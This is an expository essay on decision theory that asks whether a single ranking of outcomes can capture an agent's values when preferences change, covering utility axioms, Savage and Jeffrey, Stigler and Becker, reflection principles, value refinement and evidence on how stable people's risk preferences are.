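# Whether a ranking of outcomes can fully capture an agent's values when its preferences change

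## What a ranking of outcomes says about an agent

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit with its beliefs and values. An agent is anything able to deliberate and act, usually a person. Decision theorists describe an agent's values with a ranking of outcomes. For each pair of outcomes, the ranking shows which one the agent prefers, or that it finds them equally good. Often they replace the ranking with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

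Economists once explained decisions by how much pleasure people expected from each alternative. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that social scientists should make do with comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts how his argument made preference the basic notion. "Utility" came to mean a number that theorists construct to fit preferences, rather than pleasure.

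A ranking describes an agent's preferences at one time, and those preferences can change. Pettigrew's *Transformative experience and decision theory* discusses a person deciding whether to adopt a first child. She currently values time with friends above time with family, and adopting would bring her much more family and fewer friends, so she ranks staying childless above adopting. She will keep this ranking if she stays childless, but expects to reverse it if she adopts. The problem comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul, who challenged decision theorists in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) to say which of these rankings should guide the choice.

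### The ordering axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff as example holiday destinations. The basic relation is weak preference, "at least as desirable as". A traveller strictly prefers Cardiff to Bangkok if she finds Cardiff at least as desirable as Bangkok but does not find Bangkok at least as desirable as Cardiff. She is indifferent between them if she finds each at least as desirable as the other. Indifference therefore means judging the two equally desirable, so someone who has no view about the pair is not indifferent.

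Two axioms turn these comparisons into an order. Completeness requires that, for any two outcomes, one is at least as desirable as the other. Transitivity requires that if Cardiff is at least as desirable as Bangkok, and Bangkok as Amsterdam, then Cardiff is at least as desirable as Amsterdam. The axioms are independent. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam but cannot compare Bangkok with either city violates only completeness. One who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff violates only transitivity.

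The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose the traveller with the circular preferences holds a ticket to Amsterdam. She will pay a little to swap it for a ticket to Bangkok, again to swap Bangkok for Cardiff, and again to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. She then has her old ticket and less money. The argument assumes that she can combine tickets with money, and that every swap she favours is worth some positive sum to her, however much she has already paid. John Broome defends transitivity more directly, as part of what "better" means.

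Still, some counterexamples to transitivity are hard to dismiss. In one, a thousand cups of coffee are lined up, the first without sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain may be indifferent between every pair of neighbouring cups and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last. Completeness is even more contested, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires it.

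Both axioms apply to a ranking at a single time. Someone who prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff in January but has changed her mind by June violates neither, even if she paid to change her ticket.

### From a ranking to numbers

If the set of outcomes is finite, a utility function exists for a ranking exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. Any two numbers can be compared, and their order has no cycles, so no utility function can represent a ranking that leaves two outcomes uncompared or contains a cycle. If the ranking is complete and transitive, the number of outcomes ranked below each outcome can serve as its utility. For a traveller who ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last, the utilities are 2, 1 and 0.

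The numbers 0, 1 and 500 would work just as well, since only their order matters. Such utilities are called ordinal, and averaging them is meaningless. For example, an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Raising the top utility from 5 to 10 keeps the order the same, but the second gamble then averages 5 and has the higher average.

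Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure how far apart the cities are in the traveller's preferences. An experimenter offers her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and adjusts the chances until she is indifferent. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. This is also the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability.

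This procedure assumes that she values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced this assumption with two further axioms about her preferences.

- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery giving B with some probability, and otherwise C, is at least as good as a lottery giving A with the same probability, and otherwise C.

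According to the theorem von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944, an agent's ranking of lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a utility function on the prizes such that ranking the lotteries by expected utility gives the same order. The proof doesn't require the agent to calculate anything or the utilities to measure pleasure.

The utility function is unique up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, like a temperature scale. Suppose Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff have utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1. If Amsterdam is reassigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must get 4, because each new number is four times the old one plus one. Changing the scale preserves only the ratios between differences in utility. No outcome therefore has an absolute utility, and one agent's utilities cannot be compared with another's. Two travellers may agree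 about every lottery over the three cities even if one would love to visit Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad of the three.

The same reasoning applies to one person at two times. The prospective parent has one utility function now and would have another as a parent. Each has its own arbitrary zero and unit, and neither ranking determines how to convert between them. Adding her present utilities to her later ones therefore requires a common scale from some other source.

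The economist Maurice Allais raised a famous difficulty for independence in 1953. In one version, someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 whatever the ticket and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the gamble for $2,500 in the second. No utilities for these sums fit both preferences, because the first requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

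Broome suggests describing the outcomes more finely. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a different outcome from winning nothing otherwise, perhaps because of the regret, and once the two have separate utilities the conflict disappears. This remedy is natural, but if theorists may redescribe outcomes whenever a preference fails to fit, no pattern of preferences ever counts against the axioms. Whether a ranking can capture everything an agent values depends heavily on how finely one may describe outcomes.

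### Savage's consequences and Jeffrey's propositions

Lotteries come with their probabilities attached, and most decisions do not. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) dealt with this by separating three things. States are the features of the world that the agent is unsure of and cannot control, consequences are what finally matters to her, and an act is a function from states to consequences. Going for a stroll without an umbrella is the act that yields a comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. The value of an act f is

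U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) × P(s),

where the sum runs over the states s, u is the utility of a consequence and P(s) the probability of a state. Savage proved that if an agent's ranking of acts satisfies his axioms, it determines a single probability function and a utility function unique up to zero and unit.

Belief and desire thus come neatly apart. If the stroller's ranking of acts changes, either her probabilities have changed, as after a forecast of rain, or her utilities for consequences have. (Whether anyone's final preferences, those she does not hold because of any other preference, really change in the second way is itself in dispute.)

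Savage's theorem depends on demanding assumptions. How good a consequence is must not depend on the state in which it occurs, so if someone likes lemonade only in the heat, the consequence has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather" rather than "I drink lemonade". But the theorem also requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of consequences to states, including an impossible act that gives her lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold.

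Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), dropped the division. He worked with a single algebra of propositions and, as the biographical article *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* explains, left the distinctions between acts, states and consequences to particular applications. An agent can believe a proposition to some degree, and can also find the prospect of its being true more or less desirable. Its desirability is an average over the ways in which it could be true:

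Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p),

where the pᵢ are mutually exclusive cases that together exhaust p, and P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of each case given p. Say the traveller gives "Cardiff, and dry" a desirability of 1.2 and "Cardiff, and wet" 0.4, and thinks the chance of dry weather, if she goes, is 3/4. Then going to Cardiff has desirability 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The dry visit is no more an ultimate outcome than the visit was, and she could split it further.

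In this framework, "I will prefer time with family to time with friends" is a proposition like any other. The prospective parent can assign it one probability given that she adopts and another given that she does not, and she can find it welcome or unwelcome. Jeffrey later made a first attempt to analyze preferences about preferences.

Pettigrew fits the same content into a framework of states by including the agent's utility functions in the description of the world, so that a state specifies what she will value as well as what will happen. This causes trouble in Savage's theory, because one of its central axioms is plausible only if the agent's acts don't affect how probable the states are, and adopting a child would make the new preferences likely. Similarly, a smoker can't treat her life span as a state in Savage's theory. She has to replace it with something smoking does not affect,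 such as how her body is disposed to react to tobacco. Pettigrew avoids the difficulty by assigning probabilities to conditionals of the form "if I were to perform this act, the world would be in that state". Jeffrey's formula already accounts for the effect of acts on states, because every probability in it is conditional on the act.

In Jeffrey's framework, we can infer less about an agent from her ranking. Ethan Bolker's theorem, which supplies the framework's foundations, does not guarantee a unique probability function, and the same ranking may fit two probability functions that differ even on which of two propositions is more likely. So when a person's ranking changes, we may not be able to tell from the rankings alone how much her beliefs changed and how much her desires did. James Joyce does not consider this a defect, because he sees no reason why preferences alone should reveal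 all of a person's beliefs. Adding conditions directly on the beliefs can restore uniqueness.

Including propositions about later preferences in the ranking also does not settle whether the agent's present or later preferences should count. When the prospective parent works out how desirable it would be to become someone who puts family first, she uses her current desirabilities.

### Mental states or patterns of choice

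This leaves open what a preference is. On the behaviourist reading, "she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok" summarises the choices she makes or would make. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states, and the "revealed preference" tradition in economics grew out of that proposal. Completeness is then almost guaranteed, because a person who faces two options must end up with one of them. On the mentalist reading, which most philosophers favour, a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause the choice, typically a judgement that one thing is more desirable than another. A person may have to choose without having such a judgement, so her preferences can be incomplete.

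Mentalists point out that people have preferences over things they can never choose between, such as whether they win a lottery or how Paradise is arranged. They add that a student's choice of course depends on what the student expects it to lead to, and that a record of choices does not separate this expectation from how much the student values the result. Functionalists take a middle position and identify preferences by the part they play in producing behaviour, so they can attribute preferences to animals and machines if the best theory of the behaviour requires them. Francesco Guala thinks the dispute is mostly about method, and that how much psychology economists should use depends on what they want to explain.

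Whether a ranking describes an agent's mental states or only her choices affects what counts as a change in preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor leaves. Anyone who looks only at the choices between tea and home will conclude that the ranking has reversed. A mentalist can say that the visitor values what she always did and has learned something about the friend. A behaviourist can say nearly as much by relabelling the outcome "tea with someone who offers cocaine", but knowing that this is the right label requires some view of what the visitor has in mind.

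Pettigrew makes a related distinction within decision theory. On what he calls the preference-first conception, utilities only represent preferences, so an agent cannot use them to justify what she prefers. On the deliberative conception, utilities are psychologically real, and she consults them when deciding. Paul's problem about parenthood is a problem for the deliberative conception. An observer who only wants to represent the prospective parent's preferences can record one ranking before the adoption and another after it, without giving her advice, but she has to decide before either ranking has settled what she should do.

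### Two senses of "complete" and two of "stable"

A ranking can satisfy completeness and still leave out much of what the agent values. Suppose two travellers have the same complete ranking of three cities. Both put Cardiff first, one because her sister lives there and the other because of the rugby. If the sister moved to Bangkok, only the first traveller would change her plans. Expected utility theory cannot describe the reasons behind a preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory acknowledges. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proposed a richer framework in which preferences depend on the properties an agent sees in each option. Here, a complete account means a description that leaves out nothing the agent values.

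The usual reply is to add the missing details to the descriptions of the outcomes. "Cardiff, with my sister there" can be an outcome, and so can "I get the money by lying", so a ranking can reflect values about how a result comes about. Absolute prohibitions are harder to capture this way. If a person will not kill an innocent whatever else is at stake, we can rank every outcome that includes such a killing below every outcome that does not. But nearly everything she might do carries some tiny chance of killing someone, so under this ranking those tiny chances would decide almost every choice.

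"Stable" also has two meanings. A ranking may be unchanged over time, or it may be self-endorsing, meaning that the agent would choose to keep it. Someone who has wanted cigarettes every day for forty years, but would get rid of the desire if she could, has an unchanged preference that is not self-endorsing. Someone who is devoted to her friends and would hate to become less so, but is about to adopt a child, may have a self-endorsing preference that will not last.

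The first question is whether a ranking of possible outcomes can capture everything an agent values at a given time, if the outcomes are described in as much detail as the agent cares about, including its own later preferences where those matter to it. If such a ranking exists, the second question is whether it stays the same as the agent's preferences develop or, if it doesn't, whether the agent would choose to keep it.

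## Final preferences, and whether their change is really new information

Many changes in preference come from learning something. Suppose a friend holds a lottery ticket in each hand and lets a woman take one. At first she is indifferent, but if she learns that the left ticket is this week's winner, she will strongly prefer it. Strohmaier and Messerli use this case in *Preference Change* (2023) to distinguish derived from final preferences. Her new preference is derived, since she holds it only because she prefers winning to losing and believes that the left ticket will win. A final preference rests on no other preference. Strohmaier and Messerli call such preferences fundamental, and other authors call them intrinsic.

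In Savage's terms, the news about the ticket changes only her probabilities. Some economists have argued that changes in behaviour never require a change in final preferences. If they are right, a ranking that covers a person's final preferences will stay the same for life.

### What makes a preference final

Someone can hold one preference "because of" another in two senses. The second preference may make her have the first, or it may justify the first. Strohmaier and Messerli assume that the two senses coincide in a well-functioning mind. But one preference can produce another without justifying it, as when someone's preference for David Bowie over the Bee Gees somehow makes her prefer mathematics to sociology, although none of her beliefs connect the two.

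Which preferences are final differs from person to person. Two believers may both think that God commands doing good, but one obeys God because she wants to do good, while the other does good because she wants to obey God. A preference can also be both final and derived. A citizen may prefer democracy to authoritarian rule for its own sake, and also because she thinks democracies are better at fighting corruption. If she changed her mind about corruption, she would still prefer democracy.

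News can change a final preference without making it a derived one. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who receives a letter about the death of someone she loves and loses her taste for social events. The letter caused the change, but she has not inferred from it that social events serve her other aims less well than she thought. A change in preference is derived only if the information that caused it bears on how well the option serves something else the agent wants.

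### The network argument

Strohmaier and Messerli argue that people must have some final preferences, meaning preferences that rest on no others. Suppose a person had none. Each of her preferences would rest on another, so the chain would either continue through infinitely many preferences or return to one already in it. They reject the first possibility because preferences are mental states, and a finite brain can store only finitely many of them. They reject the second because neither kind of support can plausibly run in a circle.

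The point about storage depends on the mentalist view of preferences. Someone who likes money prefers n + 1 dollars to n dollars for every whole number n, though she has never thought about most of these comparisons. A behaviourist can count them as infinitely many preferences, but they all derive from one general preference for more money, so they do not form the endless chain that the argument has to exclude. An endless chain would need a new reason at every step, and it is hard to see how a finite mind could have infinitely many reasons.

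The ban on circles is easier to doubt, though it looks right for small ones. A student may explain that she wants a career in philosophy rather than finance because she cares more about thought than about money. If she then explains this by saying that she would rather have a career in philosophy, she has justified nothing. Gilbert Harman was more tolerant of circular support in *Change in View* (1986), and larger circles are more plausible. A woman's love of walking, her friendships with other walkers and her taste for remote places may each strengthen the other two, and if she lost one she might lose them all.

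Strohmaier and Messerli accept that circles of support would be much more plausible if support meant only that the walker would not have one preference without the other. But their argument requires the supporting preference to be more basic than the one it supports, which excludes circles largely by definition. Anyone who thinks that preferences can justify each other as parts of a coherent whole can reject this premise. The walker would then have no single final preference, but her whole web of preferences could still change without her learning anything relevant. Richard Bradley calls a change that begins with the desires in such a web "desire-driven attitude change", and theories with fixed preferences have as much trouble with it as with a change in final preferences.

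In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), Bradley also doubts that any preferences are intrinsic. The economist Ken Binmore holds that an agent's preferences, beliefs and view of what is feasible should be independent of each other. As Bradley reads him, a preference is intrinsic only if nothing the agent could learn would change it. Bradley argues that people want to be rich, attractive and healthy, but not if others would envy them enough to kill them, and that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs.

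These examples count against Binmore, but a final preference can change in response to new information, as the case of the letter shows. The examples would count against final preferences only if people held every preference because of some other preference. The ice cream example does not show this. A woman would refuse the chocolate if she thought it was poisoned, but the absence of poison is not why she likes chocolate.

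The example of wealth is harder to answer. Someone who gives up a fortune to avoid being murdered is weighing the fortune against her life. Strohmaier and Messerli usually take preferences to be all-things-considered, and in that sense her preference for being rich does depend on what else she wants. But a preference for being rich, other things being equal, can be final. A list of such preferences is not a ranking of outcomes, because outcomes usually differ in several ways at once. To rank them, she also has to judge how much of one thing is worth how much of another.

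Strohmaier and Messerli also appeal to ordinary tastes. In their example, Rory prefers the smell of old books to Chanel No. 5. She may owe this to a second-hand copy of *Pippi Longstocking* that she loved as a child, but the memory explains her preference without justifying it, and she can offer no further preference as a reason for it. This is weaker evidence than the network argument, because people can have reasons they can't name. Still, it is hard to believe that every such taste rests on a further preference.

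### Stigler and Becker on addiction and fashion

The best-known case for unchanging preferences is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), by the Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977). They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They did not think anyone could prove this directly, but they argued that economists should assume it because it leads to better explanations than the alternative.

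In their theory, households do not ultimately want the goods they buy. They want what Stigler and Becker call commodities, such as health or the enjoyment of music, which they produce from purchased goods, time and skill. A household maximises a fixed utility function

U(Z₁, …, Zₘ),

where each Z is the amount of one commodity. Commodities have no market price, but each has a "shadow price", which is what it costs the household to produce one more unit. When a shadow price changes, people behave differently even though U is the same.

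Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a person hears, the stronger her taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain this without a change in taste. The commodity is music appreciation, M, and the amount a person produces at time j depends on her listening time tⱼ and her musical skill Sⱼ:

Mⱼ = M(tⱼ, Sⱼ), with Sⱼ = h(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ).

Her skill thus depends on how much music she has appreciated before and on her education, E. Suppose an hour of listening gives her one unit of appreciation as a beginner and two after a year of concerts. Each unit then takes her half an hour instead of an hour. If she responds by wanting three units a day instead of one, she will listen for an hour and a half instead of an hour. She listens more because each unit takes less time, just as she might eat more strawberries in June, when they cost less.

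Heroin works the other way round. The commodity is euphoria, and past euphoria makes future euphoria more expensive. Suppose one dose first gives a user ten units of euphoria and later only five. If he cuts back from ten units to eight, he now needs 1.6 doses, so he uses more heroin even though he gets less euphoria. This happens only if his demand for euphoria is inelastic, or responds little to price. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes heroin addiction, whereas people commonly suppose that the addiction causes the inelastic demand. They also predict that taxes and prison sentences for dealers will reduce addicts' use of harmful drugs relatively little, while a tax on a beneficial addiction such as music would have a relatively large effect.

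For fashion, the commodity is social distinction. A jacket with shoulder pads gave its wearer some distinction in the 1980s but gives none today, so someone who wanted distinction all along will have stopped wearing it. When other people dress more fashionably, a person's distinction falls, and she has to buy new clothes to restore it. This explains why people follow fashions they did not start. It also explains why fashions occur mainly in things that others can see and that do not last long, such as clothes, and not in things like car pistons.

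Information plays a different part in each of these explanations. The woman who gave up shoulder pads has learned which jackets now bring distinction. The music lover has mostly acquired a skill, and the heroin user's body has changed. Stigler and Becker treat advertising the same way. In their theory, it makes consumers believe, correctly or incorrectly, that a product yields more of some commodity. Their explanations require only that the change occur outside U.

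In the case of music, it is unclear whether this difference is real. In ordinary language, a person who "gets more appreciation out of an hour of Mozart" than she used to has come to like Mozart more. Her trained ear may be partly a skill, since she can now follow a fugue, but it may also include a liking for fugues. We may not be able to tell from her behaviour how much of the change is due to each.

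Heroin interferes with the nervous system, which realises a person's preferences if preferences are mental states. Strohmaier and Messerli conclude that it would be surprising if heavy use left all of a person's final preferences unchanged. They say the same about brain damage and sleep deprivation, and expect that growing up and pregnancy may have such effects in healthy people. This doesn't prove that final preferences change in any particular case, because a drug could alter how pleasant things feel without altering how the person ranks those feelings. But it gives a reason to expect such changes that doesn't depend on which economic model is more convenient, and Stigler and Becker do not answer it. A behaviourist could ignore this evidence, since it bears on preferences only if they are mental states.

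Stigler and Becker also claimed that no other approach was as general and powerful as assuming fixed preferences. But as Strohmaier and Messerli point out, a theory that lets preferences change is usually more general, because it includes fixed preferences as a special case. The better argument for assuming fixed preferences is that doing so makes theories simpler and keeps economists from inventing a new taste whenever an explanation fails.

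### Describing outcomes more finely

Franz Dietrich and Christian List identify a general method behind such explanations. A theorist describes the outcomes in enough detail for one fixed ranking to cover them, then attributes every apparent change in preference to new information about which outcomes the options lead to.

For the traveller in the previous section, going to Cardiff had desirability 1 (1.2 if dry and 0.4 if wet, with a 3/4 chance of dry weather). Suppose that this later rises to 1.1. She may have heard a better forecast that raises the chance of dry weather to 7/8, which gives 1.05 + 0.05 = 1.1. Or she may expect the same weather but mind rain less, so that a wet visit now has desirability 0.8, which gives 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. Following Jeffrey, *Supposition and Choice* calls the first a doxastic change, meaning a change of belief, and the second a valuational change.

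A theorist who wants to keep the traveller's values fixed can split the wet visit into smaller cases. A wet visit might have desirability 1 if the museums are good and 0.2 if they are dull. If she raises her probability of good museums from 1/4 to 3/4, the desirability of a wet visit rises from 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4 to 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.8. This redescribes the change in her values as a change in her beliefs about the museums.

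This may well be the right explanation. If so, the traveller should have heard something about the museums, and she should mind the rain again if she learns they are closed. If she has heard nothing and would happily walk around Cardiff in the rain with every museum shut, the theorist has made up a belief to avoid saying that her values changed.

Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares three ways of modelling such changes. In the simplest, the agent only gains information. In the next, her prior beliefs can also change, but her fundamental desires cannot. In the last, which he calls generalised conditioning, all of these can change. A change then begins with new probabilities or desirabilities for a set of exclusive cases aᵢ, and spreads to every other proposition b:

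Q(b) = Σ P(b | aᵢ) × Q(aᵢ),

W(b) = Σ W(b and aᵢ) × Q(aᵢ | b).

Here P is the old probability function, Q the new one, and W the new desirability function. In the traveller's case, the aᵢ are dry and wet weather. A better forecast changes Q, and minding the rain less changes W. Decision theorists can therefore reason precisely about how preferences change without assuming that desires are fixed.

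Bradley objects that the beliefs a theorist has to postulate to keep tastes fixed may be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace, and no better supported by the evidence. Dietrich and List worry that this approach makes the agent's psychology implausibly complicated, because a theorist who explains every change in preference as a change in information has to give the agent beliefs and preferences about a much larger set of possibilities.

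*A model of non-informational preference change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) offers an alternative. Options have many dimensions, and only some of them matter to the agent's preferences at a given time. Her preferences may change when different dimensions begin to matter, even if her beliefs about the options stay the same. For example, a driver may have known the crash ratings of various cars for years but begin to care about them only after she sees an accident. Her beliefs about the ratings have not changed, but someone who defends fixed preferences could reply that she has learned how terrible a crash is. It is not obvious whether to call this a discovery or a change in what she cares about.

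If outcomes are described finely enough, the claim that an agent's preferences are fixed becomes empty. Suppose a diner orders chocolate ice cream on Monday, vanilla on Tuesday and chocolate again on Wednesday, from the same menu at the same prices. A theorist can include the date in each outcome and rank chocolate on Monday above vanilla on Monday, vanilla on Tuesday above chocolate on Tuesday, and so on. No outcome appears in more than one of these comparisons, so they cannot conflict, and one fixed ranking can contain them all. If the diner had ordered the opposite each day, another fixed ranking would have fitted just as well. The claim that her preferences are fixed is therefore compatible with anything she could do, and it does not help predict what she will order on Thursday.

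Stigler and Becker were aware of this danger. They called their hypothesis both "trivial" and a "demanding challenge", and complained that appeals to taste leave a theorist with endless freedom. To avoid it, they proposed to explain all changes in behaviour by prices and incomes, which are subject to the laws of economics, in particular the law that people buy less of something as its price rises. They added that economists can use independent evidence to estimate how elastic the demand for a commodity is. This makes economists' predictions about taxes testable.

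However, the law of demand, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, is by itself only weak evidence that a single fixed ranking lies behind their choices. Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, considers a consumer with limited capacity to process information, who chooses at random but is more likely to choose bundles that she values more. If the price of a good rises and she receives enough money to make up for it, she will on average buy less of that good, or at least no more. In Bhandari's derivation, this remains true when any other function replaces her preferences, because it follows from the form of her random choices and the limit on her spending. Bhandari traces the idea that the law does not depend on rationality to a paper that Becker himself published in 1962.

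### Changes that an agent can predict

Another way to test whether a change in preference is only learning is to compare a person's present utility for an option with her expected later utility, which is the average of the utilities she might come to have, weighted by their probabilities. If she expects only to learn more about the option, the two should be equal. If she thought that further information would on average lower her estimate, she would already have a reason to lower it. Principles of this kind are called reflection principles. Bas van Fraassen proposed one for beliefs in 1984, according to which a person's present confidence in a claim should equal the confidence she expects to have later.

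Suppose a student gives a life devoted to art a utility of 8. If she is certain that she will give it a utility of 3 after business school, her expected later utility is 3, which is less than 8, so the change she expects cannot come from learning alone. Now suppose instead that she is about to spend a summer in a studio, and thinks she is equally likely to value an artist's life at 10 or at 6 afterward. Her expected later utility is (1/2) × 10 + (1/2) × 6 = 8. This equals her current utility, as it should if she will only learn more about that life.

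The test concerns what she expects beforehand. If her utility unexpectedly drops from 8 to 3, she may still have learned something. She might have thought there was a 5/6 chance of ending up at 9 and a 1/6 chance of ending up at 3, which also averages 8, and the less likely possibility came true. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a change is learning. Suppose a pill would set her utility for an artist's life to 10 or 6 depending on a coin toss. The pill would pass the test without teaching her anything about art.

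The comparison also needs a common scale for her earlier and later utilities. If she is only learning, her utilities for fully described outcomes stay the same and provide that scale. If her final preferences change, these utilities change too and cannot provide it, but a version of the test needs only her rankings. Suppose the student is certain that after business school she will prefer a career in banking to one in art. If she thinks she will prefer banking because business school will teach her something about the two careers, she should prefer it already, provided that what she will learn there does not depend on which career she then chooses. If she prefers art now, she does not regard the expected change as learning.

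Dietrich and List similarly note that anyone who treats all preference change as a response to new information must make it obey the rules of Bayesian learning, including consistency over time. This requirement keeps the method of fine description from being completely empty. A theorist can always invent a belief that would explain why the student came to prefer banking, but cannot attribute that belief to evidence if the student foresaw the change and still preferred art in the meantime.

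Some philosophers think desires are closely tied to beliefs about what is good. On this view, the student who comes to prefer banking has changed her mind about how good it is, so even a change in final preferences could be a change of belief. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley, in *Desire, expectation, and invariance* (2016), argue that rational desires can be closely connected to expectations of goodness without violating Bayesian decision theory, if there are more than two levels of goodness and the content of propositions about value is not fixed. But this doesn't make predictable changes a form of learning. If the student expects to learn from the evidence that banking is better, she should think so now. If she expects to think so because her classmates will flatter her ambitions, her belief about its goodness will change without new evidence.

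### Finding out what one values

People can also learn about their values by thinking more carefully about their options. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, call this value refinement. An agent who refines an option draws finer distinctions between the ways she could carry it out, and so finds out how much she values each version. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. At first, each thinks of dividing it as a single option, in which one person's gain is the other's loss. On reflection, the arborist realises that she mainly wants the seeds, and the baker realises that he wants the rind for his pastries, so one way of dividing the orange gives both what they want.

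Suppose an agent values one option at 5 and an alternative at 6. If she acted at once, she would take the alternative. Instead, she thinks more about the first option and distinguishes two versions of it, one that she values at 8 and another at 2. Had she chosen the option without thinking further, she would have been equally likely to get either version. Their average is 5, so her original estimate was correct for the option as a whole. But she can now choose the version worth 8, which is worth 2 more than the alternative. If the versions had been worth 5.5 and 4.5, she would still have taken the alternative, and the extra thought would have gained her nothing.

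London and Mohseni prove that an agent can expect to gain by refining the option that she already ranks highest. In the example, that is the alternative worth 6. If she discovers that it has a version worth 7 and a version worth 5, she can choose the better one. In general, let A be her best option, let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities that she may discover for its two versions, and let q be the probability of the first version given that she does A. The agent has to satisfy a reflection principle,

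U(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂],

where E stands for her expectation before she refines. She must also think it possible that u₁ and u₂ will differ, and each version must have some probability. The theorem then states that

E[max(u₁, u₂)] > U(A).

The larger of two numbers is never less than their weighted average, and is greater than it whenever they differ and both have positive weight. Since the agent thinks the values of the two versions may differ, the expected value of the better version is greater than the expected average, which equals U(A) by the reflection principle. Her other options are still available, so the expected value of refining is at least that of the better version.

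The result holds in expectation, so she may still discover that both versions of her favourite option are worth less than she thought. It also assumes that she loses nothing by refining. London and Mohseni show that if every round of refinement loses her the same amount of value and each brings a smaller expected gain than the one before, she should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the loss. In the example with the option worth 5, refinement raises what she gets from 6 to 8, so she should be willing to refine if she loses no more than 2 by doing so.

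Refinement sometimes helps an agent who does not know how to weigh two values against each other. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to criticise a friend's novel. Criticising it scores 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness, while staying silent scores 4 and 6. She then distinguishes between doing so gently in private, which scores 9 and 7, and bluntly at a party, which scores 7 and −1. These scores average to the original 8 and 3. Gentle private criticism is better than silence on both counts, so she can choose it without deciding how much honesty is worth in terms of kindness. London and Mohseni prove that this has some chance of happening whenever the agent's uncertainty allows it. If it doesn't happen, she faces the same conflict with more options.

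In all these cases the agent's ranking of her options changes, and a critic could object that she is forming new values rather than discovering old ones. The theorem does not settle this, because London and Mohseni assume that there is a full ranking for her to approach as she reflects. They begin with an imagined agent who has drawn every possible distinction and has a utility for every option, and they treat a real agent's utilities as a less detailed part of the imagined agent's.

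They also exclude transformative experiences such as becoming a parent, and consider only how an agent makes her existing commitments more precise. The prospective parent can refine her options before she decides. She might think about what time with a child would involve and find that she would value some parts of it more than she had supposed. But she also expects adoption to make her care more about family, whatever she discovers by reflecting now, and this expectation has not changed her present ranking. She therefore violates the reflection principle on which the theorem depends.

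## How stable measured preferences are in people and language models

To test whether preferences last, researchers usually ask the same people the same question more than once. Suppose a man turns down a gamble in January and accepts an identical one in June. He may have answered carelessly on one of those days, or been so close to indifferent that he could have gone either way. He may have had a pay rise in the spring and now think he can afford to lose, in which case only a derived preference has changed. Or he may mind losing less than he used to, which would be a change in a final preference. Any of these would produce the same pair of answers, so researchers need further repetitions, information about his circumstances and beliefs, his reasons, or other such evidence to tell them apart.

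### Risk, patience and generosity over the years

Economists measure attitudes to risk mainly through experiments, where people choose between lotteries, and surveys, where people say how willing they are to take risks. If the same people take part again later, researchers can compute the correlation between the two sets of results. The correlation is close to 1 if people who scored high the first time also score high the second time, and close to 0 if the first score does not predict the second.

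Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) reviewed this evidence in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* and concluded that individual risk preferences are moderately stable, whereas standard economic theory treats them as fixed. They shift systematically over the life cycle and after economic crises and natural disasters, and they vary temporarily with stress, emotions and self-control. She suggests that economists adopt the definition of stability that psychologists use for personality, which requires only that people largely keep the same rank relative to one another.

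Everyone's ranking of outcomes can change even if people keep the same order relative to one another. If everyone in a town grows more cautious by the same amount between the ages of thirty and sixty, the correlation between their levels of caution at the two ages is 1. But at sixty, each of them may refuse gambles they would have taken at thirty.

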